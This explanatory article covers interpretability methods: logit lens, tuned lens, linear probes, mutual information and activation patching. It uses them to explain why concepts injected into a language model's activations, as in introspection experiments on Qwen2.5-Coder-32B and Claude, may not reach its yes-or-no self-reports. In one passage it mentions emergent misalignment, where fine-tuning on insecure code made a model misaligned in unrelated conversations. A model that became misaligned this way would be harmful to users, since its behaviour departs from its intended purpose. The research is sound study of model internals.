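# Why information inside a language model can fail to reach its output

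## From internal state to sampled word

A language model produces text one piece at a time. For each piece, it runs a fixed series of calculations that ends in a probability for everything it might write next. Researchers can inspect the intermediate numbers, which sometimes contain information that doesn't appear in the finished text. Interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, tries to explain such cases.

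In *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, vgel pushed the internal numbers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, towards the concept "cat" while the model processed the opening of a conversation. When asked whether it detected an injected thought, the model answered that there had been none. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of this work, tried nine concepts on the same model and converted its intermediate numbers into word probabilities. A few layers before the end, the probability of "yes" was close to 100%, but by default the model still answered "no".

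A "no" of this kind has several possible causes. The last layers may have destroyed the information. It may have survived in a form that has no effect on the choice between "yes" and "no". Or it may have raised the score for "yes" while something else lowered that score by more. Telling these causes apart requires knowing how a model produces a word from a text.

### How a model arrives at a word

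The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. According to the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024), the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder has a vocabulary of 151,646 tokens, vectors of 5,120 numbers, and 64 layers. The numbers the model computes as it processes the text are its activations. They differ from text to text, unlike the parameters, which are fixed after training.

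A layer has two parts. Its attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and its feed-forward block then works on each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector; each computes something and adds it on. This running vector at each position is the residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write its last state as a plain sum:

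last state = token's starting vector + all attention outputs + all feed-forward outputs

A later layer can cancel what an earlier layer wrote only by adding a vector that points the opposite way, and the cancellation may be partial.

At each position, an attention head computes a query and compares it with the keys at that position and every earlier one. It turns the matches into weights that sum to one, then uses them to compute a weighted sum of the corresponding values. Keys and values for past tokens do not change as the text grows, so software caches them rather than recomputing them. If someone alters the activations at an early token, the stored keys and values change too, and later positions can pick up that change even after the alteration has stopped. The Qwen experiments depend on this because the researchers switched the alteration off before asking the question. In a post that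 accompanied the paper, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues describe the cache as a hidden state that persists within a conversation, even where the concept never affected the output text.

Information moves only forward through the text, so only the last position has access to all of it, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. The model generates its next token from that position in four steps.

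1. Normalisation brings the vector to a standard size. The Qwen2.5 models use a variant, listed in the *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025), that divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then rescales each entry by a learned factor.
2. The unembedding, a large matrix with one column for every vocabulary token, turns the vector into scores. A token's score, its logit, is the product of the vector with that token's column, entry by entry and summed.
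3. The softmax turns logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the total over the vocabulary.
4. The model, or rather the software around it, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

Since the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, every logit is also a sum, with one term for each attention head and each feed-forward block. Ferrando and colleagues use this to measure how much any component contributed to a given word. However, normalisation divides by the size of the whole vector, so a component that writes something large and irrelevant shrinks every other component's term. The logit therefore splits into separate terms only if one treats the divisor as a constant.

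For a contest between two words, only the difference of their logits counts. Write d for the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", and leave all other words aside. Then

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A difference of 0 gives 50%, and each extra logit multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7.

Random sampling can hide small changes in a word's probability. A word with a probability of half a percent appears about once in two hundred attempts, and common sampling settings exclude it altogether. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) sampled only from the most probable tokens that together make up 80% of the probability. Under that rule, if "no" has a probability of 98%, "yes" is never sampled. vgel and colleagues therefore read the probabilities directly. In the "cat" case above, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.150% to 0.522%, a shift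 of about 1.2 logits that nobody would notice in a handful of sampled answers.

### Injected concepts and self-reports

A self-report is a statement a model makes about its own internal state. Self-reports are hard to check because training data contain many descriptions by people of their inner lives, which a model can imitate. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, worked around this problem by putting a known state into the model and then asking the model about it.

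The tool for this is a steering vector, a direction in activation space that stands for a concept. In its simplest form it is a subtraction. To obtain a vector for text in capitals, Lindsey recorded the activations on a prompt written in capitals and subtracted those on a control prompt. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues contrasted many pairs of prompts, one asking the model to talk about the concept and the other asking it to talk about anything, and took the main direction in which the pairs differed. Concept injection then adds the vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer:

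new state = old state + α × steering vector

where α sets the strength. The experimenter tells the model that an injection may have taken place and asks whether it notices one and, if so, what it is about.

Detection means reporting that something was injected, while identification means reporting which concept it was. Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 do both about 20% of the time at the right layer and strength. Models can do one without the other. Lederman and Mahowald found large open models that correctly reported an injection and then named "apple", whatever the concept had been. A detection rate also means little without the false positive rate (how often the model reports an injection when there was none), because a model that always says "yes" would detect every injection.

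A model's self-report may be correct without depending on the state it describes. Lindsey's example is a model that calls itself a transformer-based language model. This is true, but the model learned the phrase in training and would repeat it without inspecting its own architecture. Lindsey therefore asks for grounding as well as accuracy, meaning that the description would change if the state changed. He also requires that the state influence the description through processes inside the model. A steered model that writes three sentences about cats and then concludes that it must be thinking about cats does not meet this requirement, because it inferred this from its own output.

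### Lost, unread or outweighed

Strictly speaking, information is lost only when no method can decode it from the activations. This hardly ever happens to a prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard models, two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last position. Exceptions exist only for a vanishingly small set of parameter values, which ordinary training does not reach, and billions of comparisons across six models found no collisions. The theorem does not cover vectors that an experimenter adds partway through the computation, and it guarantees only that two states differ, not that the difference is easy to use. So in practice, "lost" has to mean that a specified readout fails. A readout is any fixed way of extracting an answer from a layer, such as the model's own unembedding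 or a probe, which is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations.

A failing readout is weak evidence of loss, however. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) splits the average error of a readout (its log-loss) into three parts that add up exactly:

error = ambiguity of the input + loss in the representation + mismatch of the readout

Ambiguity is the error that no one could avoid given only the input. Mismatch is the error added by a readout that is too simple or badly fitted. A low total error means the loss is also low, but a high total error may come entirely from ambiguity and mismatch.

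Information can also be present but not read out. The choice between "yes" and "no" depends on a single direction in the residual stream, the unembedding column for "yes" minus the column for "no". In a space of 5,120 dimensions, that leaves 5,119 independent directions in which the vector can change without changing the difference between the two logits, apart from a small effect through the normalisation divisor. A probe can find a signal in those directions even though it doesn't show up in the yes-or-no answer. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025), which covers neural representations more generally, makes the same distinction between information that a network has irreversibly compressed away and information that remains but that a linear readout can't detect.

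In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave the words "The keys to the cabinet" to the small model Pythia-1B after 1,000 steps of training. The model's own unembedding scored the wrong continuation, "is", above "are". When they applied the unembedding from the end of training to the same internal vector, "are" scored higher. They call information "available" once a probe can decode it and "natively expressed" once the model's own readout scores the correct answer above the wrong one. Early in training, information can be available well before it is natively expressed.

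The remaining possibility is that the information reaches the logits and shifts them in the right direction, but larger contributions outweigh it. The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | With injection | Without injection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" minus "no" at an earlier layer | +6 | +1 | 5 |
| P(yes) at that layer | 99.8% | 73% | |
| Contribution of the last layers | −10 | −10 | 0 |
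| "Yes" minus "no" at the output | −4 | −9 | 5 |
| P(yes) at the output | 1.8% | 0.01% | |

The most likely answer is "no" in both columns. Sampling would produce "yes" about once in 56 tries with the injection and once in 8,100 without it. The last layers subtracted the same constant in both cases, so the 5-logit gap between them is unchanged, and injection multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 148 at both the earlier layer and the output. Moving the dividing line from 0 to −6.5 would let the final logits separate the two cases perfectly.

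The same gap appears to shrink from 27 percentage points to less than 2 when measured in probabilities, so anyone claiming that a signal weakens needs to state the unit. The example also shows that a "yes" at an earlier layer is not enough to establish detection. The earlier layer favours "yes" at 73% even without injection, so the information about the injection is in the difference between the two columns. vgel saw this in the real model, where "yes" also rose in the late layers of runs without injection, though less.

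*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives an extreme example. The truth is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The logit for answer 0 is always 0, and the logit for answer 1 is the truth minus 2, which is either −2 or −1. Answer 0 always wins, so an observer can learn nothing about the truth from the answer but can recover it exactly from the losing logit. A probe that beats the model's answers therefore does not prove that the logits lack the information. To show that, the probe would have to beat a decoder that uses all the logits, not just the winning word.

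The last layers of a real model may subtract different amounts in the two cases. If they left −9 in both columns, the yes-or-no scores would hold no trace of the injection. Only a probe on the final vector could then help determine whether the information was lost or had moved to a direction that doesn't affect those scores. Someone who saw only the output would see "no" from all of these models.

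### What "middle layers" means

Papers on injected concepts often say that a signal appears in the middle layers and fades before the output. "Middle layers" is misleading because it refers to two different stretches of the network. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues inject into layers 21 to 42 of 64, which they call the middle third, but they also say the signal emerges in "middle layers (50–60)", which are 78% to 94% of the way through. Lindsey remarks that two of the introspective behaviours he tested are most sensitive about two-thirds of the way through, but this refers to where to inject, not where a reading of "yes" is highest.

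In the Qwen model, "yes" starts to form around layer 48, several layers after the injection stops. The gap between injected and untouched runs is widest around layers 58 to 62. It then falls in the last two or three layers, which make up less than a twentieth of the model's depth.

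## Measuring a signal layer by layer

The rise and fall of "yes" in the Qwen model was measured only with the logit lens, and another method applied to the same vectors could give a different curve. Telling whether information about an injection was lost, unread or outweighed therefore requires more than one method.

### The logit lens

The logit lens takes the residual vector at an earlier layer and applies the model's own last steps to it:

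logits at layer l = W · norm(h_l)

Here h_l is the residual vector after layer l, norm is the final normalisation and W is the unembedding. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out that the model's output depends on h_l plus everything the later layers add, and that the logit lens sets those additions to zero. The lens therefore gives the answer the model would produce if every remaining layer did nothing. At the last layer, this is the model's actual output.

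The lens needs no training, and one pass through the model supplies the vectors for every layer. It can also be used within a layer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count the characters in a word, applied it before each attention block and each feed-forward block to find where the model suppresses the correct answer.

The investigator has to choose which words to count. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added up the probabilities of several forms of "yes", including the Chinese 是, because the most probable form in intermediate layers may differ from the one the model writes. Lederman and Mahowald divided the probability of "yes" by the probability of "no", which removes the influence of all other words. In runs where their models denied an injection, this ratio in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in runs without an injection,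 a shift of 2.3 to 6.9 logits.

However, the ratio between two words' probabilities can be misleading when both are tiny. If "yes" has a probability of 0.0003% at some layer and "no" has 0.0001%, a reading restricted to these two words gives "yes" 75%, even though both are very unlikely at that layer. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) compared restricted and full-vocabulary readings in models that judge news stories by choosing between the letters A and B. For large effects, the two readings gave results within about 0.05 of each other. In the middle layers, however, the top token was often an ordinary word instead of an answer letter.

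The main weakness of the lens is that it works only if a concept at layer l already points in the direction it will have at the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that each layer may store a concept in whatever direction is convenient for the next computation, and only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding.

Belrose and colleagues found models in which the assumption fails badly. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the most recent input token. They also measured the lens's bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B by comparing its average predictions over a large amount of text with the model's average final predictions. At most layers the two differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which is 75 times larger, differ by only 0.0068 bits. A high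 reading for "yes" may therefore reflect the lens's bias toward that word. If the bias adds the same amount to the logits in every run, subtracting the reading without injection removes it, which is another reason to report the gap between runs.

The lens can also miss a signal that is present. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) examined models that take in images and sound as well as text. In three of them, the lens showed almost no trace of the correct answer at any layer, even though probes on the same layers decoded the relevant signal with 83–99% accuracy. For similar reasons, *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, uses the lens only on the last ten layers. It treats the readings as a sign of what can be decoded and draws no causal conclusions from them.

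### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct for differences between layers. It translates the vector before reading it:

logits at layer l = W · norm(A_l h_l + b_l)

The vector b_l represents what the later layers add on average, which the logit lens treats as zero. The matrix A_l converts the coordinates of layer l into those of the last layer. Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts A_l and b_l on a body of text until the lens's word probabilities are as close as possible to the model's final ones. Training the lenses for all layers took under an hour on one machine with eight graphics processors, and they were much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better.

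A lens trained this way could still rely on features that the model ignores. To check, Belrose and colleagues found the directions that mattered most to the tuned lens at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, and erased each one from the model's vectors by setting it to its average value. The directions that mattered most to the lens also tended to matter most to the model's output (rank correlation 0.89).

More recent papers differ on how much the correction changes. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traced how a model completes the phrase about "the best of times" with "worst". Under the logit lens, the responsible components became visible only at layers 9 to 11, and everything earlier looked like noise, while the tuned lens showed them from layer 3. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) swapped one lens for the other on 100 yes-or-no prompts and found no significant effect on its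 results, though it describes this check as exploratory. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the tuned lens favours very common words in early layers, tested whether the lens itself caused this, and concluded that it reflects what those layers contain. The layer at which a signal appears can therefore depend on the lens, and the figure of layer 48 for Qwen comes from the logit lens alone.

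The tuned lens also has a drawback, which comes from its training target. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, says that the lens shows what the model will probably predict, which may differ from what the model is computing at that layer. On problems with an unstated intermediate step, it tends to skip ahead to the final answer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* reports the same criticism, which led to the Jacobian lens, a newer method that estimates a vector's causal effect on the output.

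This drawback matters when the last layers suppress a signal. In the invented example of the previous section, the last layers lowered "yes" by 10 logits relative to "no", with or without an injection. A tuned lens trained on such conversations would learn to subtract those 10 logits. At the earlier layer it would show −4 and −9, where the logit lens shows +6 and +1, so the plot would show neither the early "yes" nor the later fall. The gap of 5 logits between the runs would appear under either lens. A tuned lens trained on general text might learn little of this subtraction, so a tuned lens's readings are hard to interpret without knowing what text it was trained on.

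Neither lens accounts for the non-linear changes that later layers make to a vector. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) gives the example of an attention head that scores low under both lenses because its output points towards the answer only after a later feed-forward block has processed it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found a similar gap with function vectors, which are directions that make a model carry out a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding them worked best at layers 2 to 8, but the logit lens could read the answer only at layers 28 to 32, and for some tasks at no layer. Switching to the tuned lens raised the average share of correct readings only from 1.8% to 2.3%. A state may therefore strongly affect the output even when neither lens can read the answer from it.

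### Linear probes

A linear probe lets the data choose the direction to read. A common version, which *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) used to look for hazards, is logistic regression. Applied to injections, it would be

P(injection) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h_l + b)))

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in the residual vector, and b is a constant. The investigator collects residual vectors from many runs with and without an injection, always at the same layer and token position, and labels each one. A fitting procedure then finds the w and b that best predict the labels. The logit lens reading of "yes" against "no" has nearly the same form, except that the unembedding fixes w in advance. A probe can therefore find information that lies in any direction, including the thousands of directions that have no effect on the choice between "yes" and "no".

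This freedom lets a probe fit labels that have nothing to do with the vectors. With the 5,120 weights that the Qwen model's vectors require, a probe can almost always separate 500 training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Only accuracy on examples left out of training is therefore evidence of a signal. Researchers can also shuffle the labels at random and repeat the whole procedure many times to see how much the score varies by chance. The shuffled probes should get about half of the left-out examples right on average. With 100 such examples, their scores will range from roughly 40% to 60%, so a score of 58% with the real labels would not show that the probe had found a signal.

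Related examples also have to stay on the same side of the split. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models whether a certain object appeared in a picture. They kept all questions about a picture and its blurred or noisy copies in the same part of the data, because a probe could otherwise have succeeded by recognising pictures. Similarly, a probe for injected concepts has to be tested on concepts absent from its training data, because a probe trained and tested on "cat" may have learned only the direction for cats.

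Where the probe is applied in the text also matters. While the steering vector is active, a probe will find it simply because the experimenter added it. A reading taken at the question, after steering has stopped, is more informative because the model itself must have carried the information there.

Even a sound probe shows only that information is available. In Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the models that Fedzechkina and colleagues tested, a linear probe on the best layer identified the colour of the object in question with an accuracy of 0.85, compared with 0.12 for guessing among eight colours. A probe given only the final logits of "yes" and "no" had an accuracy of 0.14. The correct answer was "yes" whatever the colour of the object, so the model could encode the colour without affecting the answer. *Interpretability without actionability* reports a practical consequence, that mechanistic methods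 could not use a model's nearly perfect internal representations to correct its errors.

### Mutual information

A probe for "injection or no injection" doesn't show whether a state also specifies the concept. To test this, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a numbered list containing nine concepts and "no injection", and asked it to answer with a number. They recorded the probability of each digit, both at the output and, through the logit lens, at earlier layers. This yields a confusion matrix, with a row for each injected concept and a column for each reported one. Mutual information condenses the matrix into a single number, which measures how much the report reduces one's uncertainty about the injected concept:

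I = Σ P(i, j) · log2 [ P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j)) ]

Here i is the injected concept, j is the reported one, and the sum runs over all pairs. If reports don't depend on injections, P(i, j) equals P(i) · P(j), so every logarithm is zero and I is zero. The maximum of I is the initial uncertainty about which concept was injected, which is log2(9) = 3.17 bits for nine equally frequent concepts.

The following matrix is invented and has only three concepts, each injected equally often.

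| Injected | Reported "love" | Reported "truth" | Reported "programming" |
|---|---|---|---|
| love | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| truth | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| programming | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| *average* | 17% | 50% | 33% |

Mutual information is easier to calculate with an equivalent formula, the entropy (uncertainty) of the reports overall minus the entropy that remains once the injected concept is known. The averages in the bottom row have an entropy of 1.46 bits. Only "love" leaves any uncertainty about the report once the concept is known. It is injected in a third of the runs and splits evenly between two reports, which has an entropy of 1 bit, so the remaining entropy averages 0.33 bits. The mutual information is therefore 1.46 − 0.33 = 1.13 bits, out of a possible log2(3) = 1.58.

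In this example the model is right 83% of the time, but accuracy doesn't determine mutual information, which measures how much the report depends on the concept. A model that always answers "programming" is right in a third of the runs and conveys 0 bits. If it instead always reports love as "truth", truth as "programming" and programming as "love", it is never right but conveys the full 1.58 bits, because consistent mistakes identify the concept as well as correct answers do.

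The Qwen data show why it helps to look at the matrix itself. In one prompting condition, at layer 62, the model answered "programming" 99.7% of the time when that was the injected concept, but 43% of all its answers were "programming". It answered "love" 39% of the time when love was injected and 5% of the time overall, so an answer of "love" was much stronger evidence of a matching injection. It answered "death" less often when death was injected (6%) than on average (11%).

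The result also depends on how researchers fill in the matrix. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the answer "no injection" and rescaled each row to add up to 100%. Suppose a model gives 98% to "no injection", 1.8% to "truth" and 0.2% to "love". After rescaling, the row becomes 90% "truth" and 10% "love", which looks like confident identification, although the model would nearly always deny the injection. The resulting figure therefore measures what the model's probabilities reveal about the concept, even if the model would rarely report one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues note that mutual information was highest in a condition where the model detected injections no better than chance. They also accept Lederman and Mahowald's objection that such a readout may show only that the effects of steering persist, not that the model has recognised them.

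Using probabilities instead of sampled answers avoids mistaking random variation in a small sample for dependence. With nine concepts and ten sampled answers for each, a model whose answers had nothing to do with the injection would typically score around half a bit. If answers are sampled, shuffling the labels gives the right baseline, as it does with probes.

The mutual information obtained through any readout is a lower bound on the information the vector contains, because a readout can't extract information that isn't there.

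### Activation patching

Concept injection is partly a causal experiment. The researchers decide when to inject, so if two otherwise identical runs differ at layer 60, the injection caused the difference. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues say they did not intervene on the circuits involved, so their curves do not show whether the state at layer 60 affects the answer.

Activation patching tests it by moving a piece of one run into another. The investigator runs the model once with an injection and once without, and saves the vectors. In a third run, again without injection, they replace the vector at one layer and one token position with the saved vector from the injected run and let the remaining layers continue as usual. With d again standing for "yes" minus "no" at the output, the effect is

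share restored = (d patched − d without injection) / (d with injection − d without injection)

In the invented example, d was −4 with injection and −9 without. If the patch raises d from −9 to −5, that one vector restores 4 of the 5 logits that injection added, or 80%. The model still answers "no", but the vector evidently carries the signal to the output. The reverse patch, from the run without injection into the injected run, tests whether the answer depends on this vector or the signal also reaches the output by another route.

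A patch that has no effect is harder to interpret. At an early layer, the information may still be at the positions where it was injected. Patching the last position then changes nothing, even though later layers move the information there. Researchers therefore repeat the patch across many layers and positions.

A successful patch must also be interpreted carefully, because a whole vector carries everything that differs between the two runs, including any general tendency to say "yes". Replacing only its component along one direction is more specific, but may create a combination that never occurs in normal use. To address this problem when comparing the lenses with the model, Belrose and colleagues replaced the components along the ten most influential directions at a layer with values the model had produced on a different, randomly chosen text. This keeps the altered vector close to what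 the model normally encounters. The resulting changes in the lens's reading and the model's output were more similar at later layers, and somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

Some papers use "patching" more loosely. *Interpretability without actionability* uses it to mean adding a multiple of a fixed direction to the model's state. The direction is the average vector for hazards the model caught minus the average for those it missed. This shows how the model responds to a change of a chosen size, but not what the model's own state contributed.

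### What a fall in the signal means

If a signal measures high at one layer and low a few layers later, what could have happened to the information in between depends on whether we consider all token positions together or just one.

Let C be the injected concept and S_l the vectors at all positions after layer l. Once the injection has ended, layer l + 1 computes its output from S_l and nothing else. It has no independent access to C, so it cannot add information about it:

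I(C; S_(l+1)) ≤ I(C; S_l)

Mathematicians call this the data-processing inequality. It applies only once the injection has ended, which in the Qwen experiment happens at layer 42. The reading of "yes" rises several layers later, so the layers that produce this rise cannot have created any information about the injection. Either attention brought that information to the last position from earlier in the conversation, or later layers converted information that had already arrived into a form the lens can read.

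A single position can gain information across layers, because attention draws on the positions before it. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, show this in Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer model. They injected a concept into one of five sentences at layer 2 and asked the model which one. At layer 3, attention from the last position increased most towards the altered sentence in all 32 heads. The logit lens at the last position identified the right sentence in 28% of cases at layer 4, close to the 20% expected by chance. This rose to 60% by layer 12 and 72% by layer 20.

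Hahami and colleagues also subtracted the residual vector of a run without injection from that of the injected run, and measured how much of the difference still pointed along the steering vector. This quantity decayed exponentially over the layers, which they interpret as the network attenuating the disturbance. The lens shows the information becoming a more accurate answer, so the decay doesn't mean that the model was losing it. By the time the original direction faded, the information needed for the answer was represented in another direction.

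Even at the end of the network, the result depends on which logits the probe reads. Fedzechkina and colleagues found almost no information about the object's colour in the logits of "yes" and "no", from which their probe reached an accuracy of 0.14. When the probe could use the few dozen highest logits from the same final step, its accuracy rose to 0.84, nearly as high as from the best internal layer.

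A drop in a single measurement over the last layers could therefore result from any of the three kinds of failure. Even when information has disappeared from the last position, it may remain in the keys and values stored for earlier positions.

Distinguishing between lost, unread and outweighed information requires at least two tools. A probe checks for information that the answer doesn't reflect, and either the final logits or a patch can show whether that information affects the answer at all.

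| Instrument | Can it tell "lost" from "present but not read out"? | Can it tell "not read out" from "read out but outweighed"? |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | No. Both can leave it blank. | Yes, if the "yes" minus "no" gap between runs with and without injection survives at the last layer. |
| Tuned lens | Sometimes. A gap that the logit lens misses shows that the information is there, but a blank reading settles nothing. | Only at the last layer, where it adds nothing to the logit lens. |
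| Linear probe | Yes, if it succeeds on unseen examples. A failure may be the probe's own. | No. It succeeds in both cases. |
| Mutual information | Yes, if it is above the shuffled baseline for a readout that the answer doesn't use. | Yes, if calculated from the final scores of the possible answers. |
| Activation patching | No. A patch without effect fits both. | Yes, if the patch moves the final logits while the answer stays the same. |

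## The central case: injected concepts in a 32-billion-parameter model

Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models*, published on 29 October 2025, reported the results of Lindsey's experiment. He tested the company's Claude models and judged them by the text they wrote.

He drew 50 words at random and built a steering vector for each by recording the activations just before the model replied to "Tell me about" followed by the word, then subtracting the average activations for other words. The steering began shortly before the question and continued while the model answered.

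Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the sampled answers. To count as a success, an answer had to report an injection before mentioning the concept, name the right concept, and make sense throughout. Claude Opus 4.1's answers met all these conditions about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models reported one. That doesn't rule out a low false positive rate, because a model with a 3% rate would produce no false positives in 100 trials about one time in 20.

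At low strengths the model typically denied any injection, and at high strengths it became absorbed in the concept or produced garbled text. In one trial with the concept "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had reached the text even though the model's answer was wrong. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out that these results left open whether the logits would show subtler signals, because they came from sampled answers and proprietary models.

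### A first test on an open model

In December 2025, vgel tried a similar experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. In the first turn of the conversation, the user's message described the experiment, and vgel fixed the assistant's reply in advance as a pair of curly brackets. The steering was active only during this turn. In the second turn, the user asked whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message. This time vgel fixed only the start of the assistant's answer, "The answer is", and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for the next token.

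The first message had four versions. The short one only described the experiment. A longer one added a document explaining how a transformer can use its earlier activations through the stored keys and values, followed by the abstract of Lindsey's paper. Another contained the same document but wrongly stated that the injection was confined to the space between the brackets. The last replaced the document with meaningless Latin filler of the same length. The table gives the results, with the shift in logits calculated here from the probabilities of "yes".

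| First message | Concept | P(yes) without injection | P(yes) with injection | Shift in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | bread | 0.150% | 0.193% | 0.25 |
| Short | cat | 0.150% | 0.522% | 1.25 |
| With document | bread | 0.757% | 20.215% | 3.50 |
| With document | cat | 0.757% | 53.125% | 5.00 |
| Document, wrong location | cat | 3.296% | 22.266% | 2.13 |
| Latin filler | cat | 0.020% | 4.199% | 5.39 |

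vgel compared the 53% for the document with the 4% for the filler and concluded that the document did not work solely by making the message longer. Measured in logits, the comparison looks different. The filler widened the gap between injected and untouched runs slightly more than the document did. The document's advantage was its higher starting point, since it made "yes" more likely even without an injection. A longer message also gives the steering vector more tokens to act on, as vgel notes, and this could explain the wider gap in both cases. The effect of the wrong location is better evidence that the content matters. That message was about as long as the one with the correct location, and the injection was the same, but the gap fell from 5.00 to 2.13 logits.

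These figures come from one or two steering vectors, and some are coarsely rounded. vgel also lists the probability of "no", which falls from 100% to 99.609% for both concepts under the short message. Because 99.609% is 255/256, the largest value below 1 in a common 16-bit number format, the "no" column can't show a smaller drop from 100%. The "yes" column can show smaller changes because the format represents small numbers in finer steps.

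Under the logit lens, "yes" began to appear at about layer 46 and then rose in two stages. The rise from layer 46 to 52 occurred only with strong steering and a long message. The rise from layer 52 to about 60 or 62 occurred in every run, but was smaller in those without an injection. vgel suggested that one circuit may respond accurately but only to strong injections, while a later one responds more readily and produces false alarms, but warned against reading much into this pattern. In all runs, "yes" fell sharply in the last two layers.

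The model was much worse at naming the concept. vgel wrote the start of the answer, including the "yes", so that the model only had to name the thought. Even under the lens, the probability of "cat" never rose above about 0.5%. The injection mostly raised the probabilities of words such as "inject", "concept" and "thought", which also occur in the prompt.

The post also claimed that the model could detect two changes involving a misaligned version of itself, but later tests did not support this. Researchers had earlier fine-tuned the same Qwen model on insecure code and found that it became misaligned in unrelated conversations, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. vgel built a steering vector from the difference between the original and misaligned models, and in a separate test let the misaligned model process the first turn. With the document, P(yes) rose from 0.757% to 5.3% in the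 first test and 6.0% in the second. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues repeated the tests with more prompts, P(yes) changed by an average of only 2.0 and 0.8 percentage points on questions about injections, but by 16.6 and 11.9 points on ambiguous questions about other subjects. They therefore do not count the result as detection.

### Nine concepts and ten seeds

For the paper, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues kept the two-turn design and injected over layers 21 to 42. They used nine concepts: cats, bread, love, fear, death, truth, creativity, programming and music. They trained each concept's steering vector with ten different random seeds, which gave 90 vectors, and tested each vector with 24 prompts. In the accompanying post, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues say they picked the nine concepts from a longer list, partly because the model detected them well. The averages may therefore be higher than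 for concepts chosen at random.

The text of the conversation is the same with and without an injection, so any difference in the answer must come from the keys and values stored during the first turn. The prompt states that half of all trials contain an injection, and then that a concept has been injected into the current message. The second statement alone could lead a model to answer "yes", which would raise P(yes) even without an injection. Because the statement appears in both runs, it cannot by itself create a gap in P(yes) between them.

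The false positive rate in this design is the model's exact probability of answering "yes" to a fixed prompt when nothing is injected. Each prompt yields a single probability because a run without an injection uses no steering vector, so the seeds and concepts make no difference to it. Lindsey's rate came from counting sampled answers. The exact probability has no sampling error, but it doesn't show how much the result would change if the same question were worded slightly differently.

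With the short prompt, injection raised the average P(yes) from 0.2% to 0.3%. With the document on introspection, it rose from 0.8% to 39.9%. In logits, calculated from these averages, the shifts are

- without the document: ln(0.3/99.7) − ln(0.2/99.8) ≈ 0.4
- with the document: ln(39.9/60.1) − ln(0.8/99.2) ≈ 4.4

The odds of "yes" therefore grew by a factor of 1.5 in the first case and 82 in the second. The second effect is about 400 times as large as the first in percentage points, but about 11 times as large in logits. Without an injection, the document also raised P(yes) from 0.2% to 0.8%, an increase of about 1.4 logits.

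These figures are rough, because the logit of an average differs from the average of the logits. Suppose there were only two concepts, and injection raised P(yes) from 0.8% to 79% for one and left the other at 0.8%. The average P(yes) after injection would be 39.9%, as in the experiment, which corresponds to a shift of 4.4 logits. But the actual shifts would be 6.1 and 0 logits, with a mean of 3.1. The earlier results for "cat" and "bread" show that real concepts do differ.

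Rounding also affects the shifts, especially the smaller one. vgel's post gives a baseline of 0.150% for a prompt with the same wording, which would be rounded to 0.2% in the paper. With a baseline of 0.15% and exactly 0.3% under injection, the default shift would be 0.7 logits.

### Why sampled answers miss the default effect

A researcher who can see only sampled answers has to count how often "yes" appears with and without an injection. A standard formula gives the number of answers needed in each condition:

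n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two probabilities of "yes". The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists. For 0.2% and 0.3%, the result is

n ≈ 7.85 × 0.004987 / 0.000001 ≈ 39,000

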